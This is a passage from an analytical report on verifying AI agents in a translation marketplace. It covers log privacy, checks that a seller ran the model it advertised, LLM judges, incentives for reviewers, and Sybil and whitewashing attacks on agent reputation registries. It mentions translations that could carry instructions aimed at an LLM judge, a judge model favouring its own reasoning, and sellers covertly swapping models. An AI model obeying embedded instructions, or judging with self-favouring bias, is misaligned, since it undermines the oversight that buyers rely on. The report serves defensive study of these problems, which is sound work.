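A complete log of the translation company's orders would contain every contract, leaflet and personnel letter it sent out. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of what people do, information about an agent becomes information about its user. Agents may be easier to monitor than people, because so much of their activity passes through the few companies that run them. Those companies, or a government that pressures them, could abuse that access. Logs can also count as personal data under European law.

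Chan and colleagues' first answer is to collect no more data than the risk justifies. Activity can be monitored in real time without being stored, and in 2024 some cloud providers were already promising business customers that they would check for abuse without keeping logs. Google's version of this promise allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours. This protects customers well, but an investigator who first heard of the Medicare breach on day 54 would have had no such logs to consult.

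Other proposals limit who can see the records rather than how long they are kept. Most readers could see only totals, or entries without names. An investigator who needed a named person's records would have to request them specifically, give a compelling reason and perhaps get an independent adjudicator's approval. Chan and colleagues also mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the data. They present all of these as options that need more research. A trust would be an elaborate arrangement for a company that buys translations.

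Credentials create a privacy problem because an identity provider that verifies every order can see whom the company deals with. South and colleagues suggest credentials that support *selective disclosure*, where the holder reveals only the facts a transaction requires. A seller could confirm that the buying agent may spend $50 on this job without learning the company's monthly budget. However, setting up a way to cancel and renew these credentials takes extra work, whereas OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for this.

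The company keeps its original contracts anyway, so the log can hold a fingerprint of each one instead of a second copy. If a dispute arises, the company produces the contract, and a matching fingerprint shows that it is the text the agent received. Finished translations need to be kept in full, because a seller may not keep them and another run may not reproduce them. The company could encrypt them and require two people to open them. Six months would be a sensible minimum, as it is about twice the delay in either incident, but translations of medicine labels should stay on file for as long as anyone uses the medicine.

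## Checking completed work when outputs vary

Monitoring can stop a suspicious order, but the company still has to check the translation that comes back. It needs to check separately whether the seller ran the advertised model and whether the work is good. A seller can run the promised model and return a leaflet with the wrong dose, or secretly use a cheaper model and return a perfect translation. A seller who gets the dose wrong owes the company a correction, while one who secretly switches models has broken the contract and will probably do it again on a harder document.

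Because the company often cannot judge a translation itself, the advertised model is part of what it pays for.

### Why a second run may not match

The obvious way to check the model is *re-execution*, running the same model on the same input and comparing the results. A mismatch does not prove that the seller cheated, because language models can give different outputs for the same input.

Part of the variation is deliberate, because a model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones. Buyer and seller can remove it by agreeing on a *seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator. The rest comes from rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

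Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies server load as the main reason that identical requests get different answers. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can slightly change the results. The type of chip and its software version also matter. If two candidate words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

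### Making honest runs identical

One remedy is to control everything that affects the rounding. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial system from their company, Eigen Labs, that takes this approach.

1. The buyer signs a request that fixes the model, the software version, the type of chip, the sampling settings and the seed.
2. The operator runs the model, publishes an encrypted copy of the request and output, and signs a receipt with a digital fingerprint of each.
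3. For a fixed period, anyone can challenge the result. A committee of verifiers, who have put down deposits, then repeats the run inside secure chips that keep the text private.
4. Each verifier compares the two outputs byte by byte. If at least two-thirds of the votes confirm a match, the result stands. Otherwise the operator loses its deposit.

In 10,000 runs on Nvidia H100 chips, every output matched. This shows that exact repetition is possible, though the runs repeated 1,000 prompts on two machines and so are not 10,000 independent pieces of evidence. Exact repetition added about 1.8% to the response time. When the team compared an H100 with the older A100, none of the outputs matched, so verifiers need the same type of chip as the operator. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until the team turned on error correction.

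A match shows that the declared model produced this output from this input. The check does not cover web searches or other outside tools the agent used, which Alves and colleagues leave to future work. The verifiers also need a copy of the model, so the method does not work for a seller who rents a closed model from its developer. A dishonest operator can still cheat on jobs that it expects nobody to challenge. Under the voting rule, anyone who controls more than a third of a committee's votes can also make an honest operator's result fail.

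### Allowing for small differences

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows for rounding differences between machines and tests whether the differences in output are small enough for rounding to explain. This takes less computation than a full second run. Generation is slow because each word depends on the ones before it, but a verifier already has the finished text and can process all the words in one pass. The paper puts the overhead at about 1% of the original run, although its timings for a typical request, 33 milliseconds of checking for 1,278 of generation, come to 2.6%.

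The verifier compares the model's internal values as well as its words. When Wang and colleagues ran the same model on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090, 1,240 of 3,584 internal values matched exactly and nearly all the others were close. When the seller's side used a *quantized* version, which saves money by storing the model's numbers less precisely, only 29 matched exactly. With the thresholds they chose, the test caught 99.85% of cheating runs and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest ones. They tested only one small model, with 7 billion parameters, so other models would need their own thresholds.

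A seller might try to cheat on this test by generating the translation with a cheap model, then running the text through the expensive one to get plausible internal values. VeriLLM therefore also checks that the expensive model would have produced those words. The verifier needs the model itself, as with EigenAI.

### How many jobs to check

No buyer has to check every job. Suppose a share *a* of a seller's jobs is bad, and a check catches each bad job with probability *d*. One randomly chosen audit then finds a bad job with probability *ad*, and *N* audits find at least one with probability

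1 − (1 − *ad*)^*N*.

If a tenth of the jobs are bad and the check is perfect, 30 audits have about a 96% chance of finding at least one bad job. If the check catches only 1% of bad jobs, it takes about 3,000 audits to reach a 95% chance. The number of audits needed hardly depends on the total number of jobs, so auditing a large seller means checking a much smaller share of its jobs than auditing a small one.

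The company has to apply the formula to each seller separately. If it spreads 30 audits over ten sellers, each seller gets three, and one who cheats on a tenth of its jobs has a 73% chance of escaping detection. The company could accumulate 30 audits per seller over ten months, but it would then detect cheating late. It should also wait until delivery to choose which jobs to audit, since a seller who knows the selection in advance can do just those jobs properly.

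The formula leaves out false alarms. At VeriLLM's 1.9% false-alarm rate, 30 audits of an honest seller have a 44% chance of producing at least one flag. It would be better to audit 60 jobs and act only on four or more flags. An honest seller would then fail about 3% of the time, and a seller who cheats on a tenth of its jobs about 93% of the time. Quality checks need a similar allowance for the 2% of honest translations that fail.

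### Random audits with proofs

Outsiders cannot rerun a model that its developer keeps secret. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the developer prove its work on a few randomly chosen requests.

1. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its full-precision model, which commits it to that model without revealing it.
2. With every answer, it stores a record of the model's choices, about one kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, and sends the customer a fingerprint of the record.
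3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving an answer, it reveals itself and demands a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model along the same sequence of words and proves how far its word probabilities were from those in the record.

The auditor flags an answer if too many gaps are large. In tests on Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA3, gaps above 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) occurred at 0.017% of steps in honest runs, 1.7% in runs with reduced precision and 11% in runs with a smaller model. The table applies the sampling formula to the detection rates that Guo and colleagues measured across several models.

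| How the provider cheats | Chance that one audit of an affected answer catches it | Audits for a 95% chance if a tenth of answers are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a smaller model | 42% to 99% | 29 to 70 |
| Runs the right model at lower precision | 1.3% to 10.3% | 290 to 2,300 |

Detection rates are low because the thresholds are set to keep false alarms below an estimated one in 100,000. Guo and colleagues saw no false alarms in their tests, but they tested only thousands of requests, so they estimated the rate with a statistical model of rare events. They suggest running 3,000 audits a day and rejecting any provider that gets four or more flags in a day. An honest provider would almost never fail. A provider that cheated on a tenth of its requests, with a 1% chance of being caught each time, would have at least a 30% chance of failing on any given day and would almost certainly fail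 within a month.

Keeping the records slows the service by 1% or less. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so 70 proofs take at least as long as 28,000 answers. That added time is negligible for a provider that handles billions of requests a day, but not for a translation seller with 100 jobs a month.

Guo and colleagues present the method as needing no trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its proofs inside an Intel secure chip. A purely mathematical proof would remove that dependence but take substantially more computation. The fingerprint also commits the provider to one model without showing that it is the advertised one. A provider could also use lower precision on fewer than the assumed 10% of requests. At 1%, the number of audits needed could rise to about 23,000.

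*FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) is more ambitious. Its proof is meant to cover hidden instructions and hidden reasoning, work without changes to the provider's normal software, and be checkable by anyone on an ordinary computer. Hidden instructions matter to the translation company because a seller could run the right model but tell it to keep its answers short to save money.

### Attestation by secure chips

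A secure chip can identify the program in use while each job runs. It computes and signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and the buyer compares that fingerprint with the expected one. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on Nvidia's H100, far more than EigenAI's 1.8%, but this method covers every job and nobody has to repeat the work.

The buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes extract secrets from these chips by measuring side effects such as the timing of memory access. A seller could also run the attested program for some jobs and a cheaper one for the rest, so the chip should sign each output as well as the statement that the program was running.

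| Method | What a pass shows | Reported cost | What a dishonest seller could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-execution | The declared model produced this exact output | 1.8% more time, plus a full second run for each check | Cheat on jobs that nobody challenges |
| Re-execution with a tolerance | The output is very likely to be the declared model's | About 1% to 3% of the original run for each check | Cheat on jobs outside the sample |
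| Random audits with proofs | The provider rarely departs from a model it committed to | Up to 1% on every job; each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the answer | Cheat rarely, or commit to a worse model |
| Secure chip | The expected program ran on genuine hardware | About 20% on every job | Attack the chip, or use it for only some jobs |

### When the seller will not cooperate

All four methods need the seller's help, and a stranger selling $50 translations may refuse. A buyer can test the model without that help. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes asking it an innocuous question many times and comparing the spread of its one-word answers with that of the model the seller claims to use. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses five prompts with a fixed set of possible answers, and can also estimate what share of requests went to a substitute model.

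Outside tests need few resources but are less dependable. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), tests that rely on output alone are often not robust to realistic model swaps, and many stronger tests need access that hosted services don't provide. Results also vary by model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier separated quantized versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the original almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the 8-billion-parameter version.

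A buyer can run stronger tests if the seller uses an openly available model and accepts instructions about its settings. *DiFR* (2025) detects 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens if both sides use the same seed. Without a shared seed, the buyer can ask for the least random setting and replay the request on a trusted copy of the model. The translation company could use these tests on the vendor that supplies its buying agent's model. They are harder to use on a seller's agent that accepts only documents and returns only translations.

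### Judging the quality

None of these methods shows that a translation is good. Good translations differ in wording, so the company has no single right answer to compare the work with. It can still divide the checking into parts that a program can do and parts that need judgement.

Ordinary software can confirm that every number, unit and product name in the source also appears in the translation, that no paragraph is missing, and that the text is in the right language. These tests cost almost nothing, so the company can run them on all 1,000 jobs. They would catch a missing dose but not "take weekly" in place of "take daily". The company needs a reader who knows both languages to catch that kind of error. At $6.67 for a ten-minute review, 30 reviews cost $200.

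A language model can judge the work for much less money, but it makes mistakes too. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) had small models check individual reasoning steps in 200 worked answers. The models were right between 52% and 68% of the time. A majority vote was right 68.7% of the time, only one point better than the best single model. A majority vote of five independent judges, each right 64% of the time, would be right about 75% of the time, so these models probably made many of the same mistakes.

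One of the judges, GPT-OSS-20B, approved its own reasoning 44 percentage points more often than a rival's. Favouritism may explain part of this gap, but the rival was a much smaller model, so its reasoning may have deserved more rejections. In a separate test on ten mathematics problems, human auditors scored 0.77 on F1, a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, while the single models scored between 0.30 and 0.50. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and the largest has about 20 billion parameters, so current judges may do much better.

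The company should therefore measure its own judge on translations whose quality it already knows. It can then correct the judge's figures. If the judge rejects a share *f* of all jobs, catches a share *s* of bad ones and wrongly rejects a share *u* of good ones, the true share of bad jobs is

(*f* − *u*) / (*s* − *u*).

Suppose the judge catches 80% of bad translations, wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, and rejects 80 of the month's 1,000 jobs. The formula gives an estimated rate of bad translations of 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%, which is half the judge's 8% rejection rate. The formula corrects the monthly total but does not show which rejections are wrong, so a person should check a rejected job before the company refuses to pay. The company should also avoid a judge from the same model family as the seller's agent, and treat the translation as untrusted text that could contain instructions to the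 judge.

### Who checks the checkers

A reviewer can cheat as easily as a seller, by approving every translation without reading it. Most translations are fine, so these approvals will usually be right. The usual remedy is to give each job to several reviewers and penalize those who disagree with the rest.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a later and longer version of the same framework, sets out such a rule in detail. Programs, language models and people vote on each piece of work, which passes if the votes in favour represent at least two-thirds of the voters' deposits. Voters first submit sealed votes, so they can't copy each other. A human auditor who agrees with the verdict earns 6 units. One who disagrees earns nothing and may lose 8 units. The probability of that loss falls from 50% for auditors with the worst reputation to 35% for those with a perfect one.

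Huang and colleagues assume that an honest person judges a piece of work wrongly 30% of the time. If the panel's verdict is always right, an honest auditor with the worst reputation can expect

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0 units

per vote. A malicious auditor who always votes the wrong way can expect −0.5 × 8 = −4.0 units. The rule therefore separates honest auditors from saboteurs, but it does much less to discourage lazy ones. The 2025 paper estimates that 70% to 85% of reasoning steps are correct. At 85%, an auditor with the same reputation who approves everything can expect 0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × 0.5 × 8 = 4.5 units, more than the honest one. With the company's translations, 98% of which pass, the figure is 5.8.

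The rule can also penalize an auditor for being right. Suppose five auditors with equal deposits review a patient leaflet. Four are general linguists and pass it. The fifth, a pharmacist with a perfect reputation, notices that a weekly dose has become a daily one and votes to reject. The leaflet passes with 80% of the vote. The pharmacist loses some reputation and an expected 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 units, whereas voting with the others would have earned 6 units.

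A pharmacist who expects this has a reason to stay quiet. If an auditor thinks the panel will pass a job with probability *q*, and the chance of a penalty for disagreeing is *p*, a vote to pass is worth 6*q* − 8*p*(1 − *q*) and a vote to reject is worth 6(1 − *q*) − 8*pq*. The first is larger whenever *q* is more than one half, so auditors can expect to earn more by voting for the likelier outcome, whatever they think of the translation. Sealed votes prevent copying, but auditors can still guess how the panel will vote.

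This would matter less if panels were nearly always right. Huang and colleagues give an example in which four of five human auditors must vote correctly. Each auditor has a 10% chance of being malicious and otherwise a 30% chance of error. They say the panel reaches the right verdict 84.7% of the time, but their formula gives about 39%. The formula also assumes that auditors' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for four linguists who all lack medical training, or for several copies of one model.

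VeriLLM also penalizes verifiers who disagree with the majority. The rule is easier to defend there because the verifiers are repeating a calculation that has a right answer. An operator who loses the first vote can pay for a second, larger panel, and gets the fee back if that panel rules in the operator's favor. By the paper's formula, if 70% of all verifiers are honest and honest checks almost never go wrong, a second panel of 58 is enough to be right 99% of the time. Enlarging the panel would not help an expert who is outvoted because the other verifiers lack the relevant expertise.

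For questions of quality, scoring reviewers on jobs where the company already knows the answer is safer. The 2025 *TRUST* paper suggests planting errors at three levels: obvious, subtle, and detectable only by a specialist. Honest reviewers should approve less often as the work gets harder, while those who approve everything will have the same high approval rate at all three levels. The company could plant a changed dose in a few leaflets and base reviewers' bonuses on whether they find it. When a reviewer rejects a leaflet that the others passed, the company should ask why and have a second pharmacist check before anyone prints the leaflet or loses money.

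## Using and building a reputation record

Each time the company checks a translation, it learns something about the seller. It can use these results to build its own reputation record, or consult a public record that any buyer can add to. The arithmetic is the same for both, but strangers can tamper with a public record.

### From results to a score

The share of successful jobs is a poor score, because it ignores how many jobs there were. A seller with 9 successes in 10 jobs and a seller with 900 in 1,000 both have a 90% success rate, but the longer record is much better evidence. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that takes the number of jobs into account. If a seller has *r* successes and *s* failures,

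score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The formula adds one success and one failure to every seller's record, so a seller with no history scores 50%. The score is the average of a *beta distribution*, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is, given the results so far. The curve also gives a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true rate.

| Record | Share of successes | Score | 95% range for the true rate |
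|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs | None yet | 50.0% | 3% to 98% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 83.3% | 59% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 91.7% | 72% to nearly 100% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 89.9% | 88% to 92% |

A cautious buyer can rank sellers by the low end of the plausible range for their true success rate instead of by their raw score. This puts a seller with 900 successes in 1,000 jobs above one with ten perfect jobs, whose score is higher but whose true success rate could easily be below 80%.

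Jøsang and Ismail let a buyer record a result as part success and part failure, and give expensive jobs more weight. A translation that needed small repairs, for example, could count as half a success and half a failure. They also give a review less weight if the reviewer has little standing, and none if the reviewer is unknown. By their formula, a report of nine successes and one failure counts as 3.6 successes and 0.4 failures if the reviewer has eight good marks for past advice and no bad ones.

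Old results should also count for less, because the seller may have changed. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the running totals by a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1 before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.95, the totals never exceed the equivalent of 20 jobs. Suppose a seller passes 300 jobs in a row, then secretly switches to a cheaper model and fails half of the next 20. The score drops to about 67% with a factor of 0.95, but only to 96.6% without forgetting.

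Faster forgetting makes the score less fair to honest sellers. With a factor of 0.95, one unlucky failure lowers the score of a seller with a perfect record from 95% to 91%. A factor of 0.99 retains about 100 jobs' worth of evidence, which is a month's work for each seller if ten sellers share the company's 1,000 monthly orders. That seems a reasonable starting value.

### Separate records for different work

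A seller who translates web pages well may be bad at contracts. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate "reputation card" for each kind of task and recording the method used to check each result. In the paper's example, a buyer needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has done 500 debugging jobs with 92% success, but its only security work is ten jobs checked by automated scanners. A newer agent has done 30 security audits with 85% success, all checked by human experts. A single overall score would favour the first agent. Under the proposed design, the buyer ignores the debugging record, gives more weight to the expert reviews and hires the newer agent.

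The design chooses sensibly between the two agents, but the one it picks may still not be good enough. By the beta formula, the newer agent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 94%, and a buyer with $10 million at risk might reasonably hire neither. The proposal is also an untested sketch. It ranks types of check from weak to strong but doesn't specify how many automated tests are worth one expert review, so nobody could yet calculate a score from it. Chishti and colleagues list this as an open problem.

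The translation company can avoid the problem by keeping its automated and human checks in separate columns. It should be more careful about splitting the record by type of work. If ten sellers share 1,000 jobs a month across four kinds of document and five languages, each seller's record for one kind of document in one language gains an average of only five jobs a month. The company probably only needs to separate work where a mistake would be serious, such as contracts and medicine labels, and can pool the rest.

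### ERC-8004

A private record doesn't help the company judge a seller it has never used. ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum, is meant to provide a public record. Ethereum is a *blockchain* (a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can alter it). De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published an early draft of the standard in August 2025 (*ERC-8004*, 2025), and the system went live in January 2026. Blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

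The standard defines three registries.

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services and how to reach them.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each consists of a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime", and can link to a file with further evidence, such as proof of payment.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by re-execution or by attestation from a secure chip.

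ERC-8004 leaves most of the difficult decisions to others. It sets no common scale for ratings and does not require reviewers to have bought anything. The registry can average an agent's ratings, but whoever requests the average must first choose which reviewers to include. De Rossi and colleagues expected outside services to calculate proper scores and left it to whoever runs the validation to penalize dishonest validators.

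The early draft had sellers authorise each customer to leave feedback. The deployed version accepts ratings from any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. An owner can still rate their own agent by opening another account, which is free. Each agent's identity is a transferable token, so an owner could also sell it along with the agent's ratings.

### What the registries contained

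In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings, but no working validation registry. Most of the agents were placeholders, and few had both a valid registration file and a declared service.

The researchers looked for false reviewers by tracing where each reviewer's account got its first money. Somebody who opens many accounts usually has to fund them all, so the researchers flagged groups of reviewers with the same original funder. They then removed those reviewers' ratings to see what remained.

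| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
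| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Unrelated people can get their first funds from the same service, so a shared funder does not prove a shared owner, and Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns. But the reviewers' behaviour often supports the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, one group of 20 accounts wrote almost three-quarters of all ratings, and most of its scores were exactly 70. The method can miss false reviewers because it leaves out accounts whose first money came through a smart contract (a program on the blockchain). On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards.

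The ratings would be hard to use even if every reviewer were honest. Some were scores out of 5, some were scores out of 100, and others were a seller's revenue in dollars. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had no evidence of a payment or task. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two scores had almost no correlation (0.05), so it is unlikely that both measured the agent's quality.

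A simple average is also easy to manipulate. The registry accepts numbers as large as 10^38, positive or negative. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 prevents this, but a seller can still buy a better average. If *n* ratings average *m*, the number of perfect scores needed to reach a target *t* is

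*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*).

A seller with 50 ratings that average 80 needs 50 more perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost about 14 cents on Base. Using the median (the middle rating) would limit the effect of one extreme rating, but 51 false reviewers could still outvote 50 honest ones for about the same 14 cents.

The study did not examine whether anyone lost money by relying on these scores. Little money was at stake on Base, where the median agent with identifiable payments had received 70 cents. The findings come from a young market with little trade and do not show that ratings backed by real purchases would be equally bad. But a market with more money would also give sellers more reason to cheat.

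### Cheap names and false reviewers

Economists and computer scientists identified both weaknesses long before language-model agents existed. One is *whitewashing*, in which a seller abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied it with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players meet new partners each round and can freely change their names. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing.

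If players treat newcomers like everyone else, a player can cheat, change names and cheat again, earning 2 points every round. Established players can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means cheating them in their first round while the newcomers cooperate. A player who cheats and then changes names now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point over two rounds, compared with 2 for honest play. But honest newcomers lose a point too.

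Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no arrangement produces substantially more cooperation than one that distrusts newcomers. Some of this distrust is unavoidable as long as players can easily take new names.

The translation company could impose dues by paying newcomers less. A seller who cheats saves $5 a job. If audits usually expose the cheating after 60 jobs, the seller has gained $300 by then and can return under a new name. Paying newcomers $40 instead of $50 for their first 30 jobs would cancel that gain, but it would also cost every honest newcomer $300, and some would not join. The beta formula imposes much weaker dues, because a new identity needs only eight successes in a row to reach a score of 90%.

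Friedman and Resnick also suggest "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A certificate provider checks each person's identity and issues them one pseudonym per marketplace, without revealing their name to anyone there. This would prevent whitewashing while protecting privacy. With agents, the provider would have to issue the certificate to the operator, because an operator limited to one name per agent could get a new name by creating another agent.

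The other weakness is the *Sybil attack*, in which one party controls many false identities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. ERC-8004 deliberately has no such authority.

Better formulas solve only part of the problem. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no useful score can resist Sybil attacks if it is *symmetric*, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the participants are. An attacker can copy the whole pattern around a respected seller, using a false identity for every participant, and the fake seller will earn the same score.

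The proof does not cover scores that start from a particular buyer or from parties the buyer already trusts. Cheng and Friedman showed that some of these asymmetric scores resist the attack, according to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021). Jøsang and Ismail's weighting of reviewers works similarly if the buyer decides whose advice has been good, because a thousand unknown reviewers then add nothing to the score.

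AgentValve applies this idea to payments. Suppose the translation company trusts a partner firm with up to $500 of business, and the partner trusts a certain seller with up to $200. The company's agent can then pay that seller at most $200 by this route. Each payment uses up part of the limit until the buyer reports on the work. A good report restores the amount, and a bad one removes it permanently. The seller can create any number of false identities that vouch for each other, but all the money still has to pass through the $200 link.

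In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limits, and approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. The scheme has to start with participants that everyone assumes to be honest, and new sellers pay one of them a fee to join, another form of dues. It limits how much a buyer can lose to dishonest sellers but does not measure how well anyone translates.

### Whether an agent can have a reputation

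Even with honest reviewers, it is unclear what a rating of an agent refers to. In a public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that people will distrust the ratings because an agent's outputs never match its earlier ones. This objection goes too far, since human translators never produce the same text twice either, and a score predicts how often work will succeed, not what each output will be.

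*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation works for people because each person has one body, which lasts, suffers from penalties and cannot be copied, and that language-model agents differ from people in these four ways.

- An agent is an assembly of parts, including a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of them without changing its name.
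- Its character depends on its instructions and can drift during a long conversation.
- Its memory is detachable. The model's internal numbers stay fixed while it works, and the operator can erase or edit any notes it keeps.
- Anyone who runs it can copy or discard it at almost no cost.

They compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose personalities may not share memories. They list eight conditions that a reputation system needs. The table shows how each condition applies to an agent and, to test their argument, to an operator whose legal identity the buyer has verified.

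| Condition | An agent | A verified operator |
|---|---|---|
| Its identity persists | The name can outlast everything behind it | Yes, while the business exists |
| Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | Only until somebody changes a part | Partly, since the operator can also change models |
| The same parties meet again | The next job may go to a different version | Yes |
| Both sides remember | Only if the operator keeps the memory | Yes |
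| Others can observe what it did | Only with good checks and logs | Only with good checks and logs |
| Penalties hurt it | Doubtful | Yes, it loses income |
| A new identity is expensive | No | Moderately, since it needs a new legal identity |
| Others learn from its penalties | No, if each agent has only its own context | Yes |

The case against rating agents by name is convincing. An operator can silently change an agent's model, which Hu and colleagues call *config-swap laundering*, and keep a good record while the work gets worse. It can also escape a bad record by whitewashing. Someone else can copy a trusted agent's behaviour, alter the copy, and benefit from its resemblance to the original. More reliable models would not prevent any of this. Future models that learn on the job might remember a penalty, but their behaviour would also keep changing, so their past results would be a worse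 guide to their future work.

Reputation can help a buyer choose an agent even when it does not discourage bad behaviour, so the conclusion that it is "structurally inapplicable" to agents is too strong. Discouraging bad behaviour requires an agent that responds to penalties, and in the game experiments reputation improved agents' conduct less than contracts did and sometimes hardly at all. Helping a buyer choose requires only that past results predict future ones. Reviews help buyers avoid a lamp model that burns out, for example, even though they have no effect on the lamp. An agent's record can help buyers in the same way for as long as the agent's parts stay the same.

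Hu and colleagues also discuss whether buyers should hold the operator accountable. They accept that this works for today's services with identifiable operators, but expect it to fail as chains of delegation lengthen, because the person at the end may be blamed for decisions they did not control. They expect it to fail completely for agents with no owner. To the objection that companies have reputations but no bodies, they reply that shareholders, executives and employees suffer when a company's reputation falls. But this reply also supports rating operators, because people lose money when an operator loses customers.

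Their forecast may be right about agent markets as a whole, but an individual buyer doesn't have to deal with every agent. The translation company can refuse to buy from an agent without a verified operator, and can hold its direct seller responsible for any subcontractors. A more immediate problem is that many operators hide who they are. Most of the resellers in the study of shadow APIs, for example, had no transparent identity. A rating of an anonymous operator has nearly all the weaknesses of a rating of an agent.

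### Two records for each seller

An operator's good reputation does not guarantee that its newest model is good. Hu and colleagues propose *configuration binding*, a cryptographic link between an agent's identity and its exact parts, so that changing any part resets its reputation. AgentReputation has no such safeguard. Its record of each result includes the agent, the task, the type and strength of the check, the outcome, the time and any later dispute, but not the agent's version, so a seller could swap models without affecting its cards.

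If every change reset the whole record, a seller that updates often would always look like a newcomer. Hu and colleagues also do not specify how large a change must be to count. The company can get most of the benefit of resetting by keeping two records. The operator's record continues through every update, while the current version's record restarts when the operator reports a significant change or the company's tests detect one.

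Suppose an operator has 900 successes in 920 jobs and then installs a new model, which succeeds in 12 of its first 15 jobs. The operator's earlier record gives a score of 97.7%, but the new model scores only 76.5%. The operator has probably been honest, so the company has no reason to drop it. However, the company should treat the new model as untested, send it easy work and check every job until the results improve.

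A private record of this kind avoids most of the problems with public ones. Only the company can add to it, so outsiders can't post false reviews, and every entry corresponds to a real order. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested reputation in a similarly controlled setting, where one coordinating program assigned the tasks, evaluated the results and gave more work to agents with better records. When malicious agents were added, the system contained 99.3% of the bad output and restored the success rate to 99.8%. The result does not carry over to an open market, where nobody controls who joins or evaluates all the work. It is more relevant to a company that manages its own list of sellers.

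Counting unchecked work as successful is the easiest way to spoil a private record. Suppose a seller has delivered 500 translations, of which the company audited 30 and found three bad ones. The seller scores 99.2% if the company records the other 470 as successes, but 87.5% if it counts only the audited jobs. The company should also record who was at fault, since a translation that failed because of a garbled source file is not evidence against the seller.

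### Reading someone else's score

The company still needs public ratings when it considers a seller for the first time. Suppose it wants a contract translated, and a registry shows a seller at 96 out of 100, based on 400 ratings. The company can apply the following rules.

1. Find out what the number measures. If 100 of the ratings are for uptime and 300 are for quality, use only the 300.
2. Keep only ratings with evidence of a real purchase. Suppose that leaves 60.
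3. Count reviewers who appear to belong to one party as a single reviewer. If 46 of the 60 share an original funder, the company has the equivalent of 15 ratings.
4. Keep only recent ratings for the same kind of work, from after the last known change of model. Suppose three of the 15 concern contracts.
5. Calculate the range as well as the score. Three successes out of three give a score of 80%, but the true rate could be as low as 40%.
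6. Estimate what it would cost to fake the ratings that are left. A seller who poses as a customer gets its own payment back, so three false purchases at $50 might cost only the transaction fees.
7. Find out who would lose money if the score fell. If the operator is anonymous, assume that it can abandon the record at any time.

This seller is practically a newcomer to translating contracts, despite its 400 ratings. The company could ask it to translate one short contract that contains nothing confidential, have someone who reads both languages check the translation, and enter the result in the company's own record.

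## Setting payment, escrow and stakes

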